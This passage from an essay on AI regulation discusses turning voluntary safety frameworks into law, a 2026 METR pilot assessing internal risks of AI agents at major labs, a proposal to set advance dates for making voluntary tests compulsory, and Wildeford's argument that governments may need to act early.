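AI law has partly followed the path that Wildeford recommends. Safety frameworks were voluntary until California made them compulsory for large developers. Outside evaluation is at an earlier stage. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot that looked at the risks of AI agents inside their companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Lawmakers can copy the pilot, and METR's later work at Anthropic gives them a good idea of which powers an evaluator lacks.

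If lawmakers wait for a voluntary practice to work before requiring it, its success can make a law look unnecessary. The NRC declined to require severe accident guidelines in 2015 partly because operators already had them. If the practice fails, lawmakers have nothing proven to adopt. A law could avoid this by setting a date in advance when companies' voluntary tests will become compulsory unless the legislature decides otherwise. Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded testing body follows a similar sequence but has no fixed date.

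Wildeford himself doubts that AI allows much time for this. Aviation had decades to develop safety standards, while AI systems can go from guessing at a task to outperforming people within two or three years. He concludes that governments may have to step in earlier than usual and risk getting some rules wrong.
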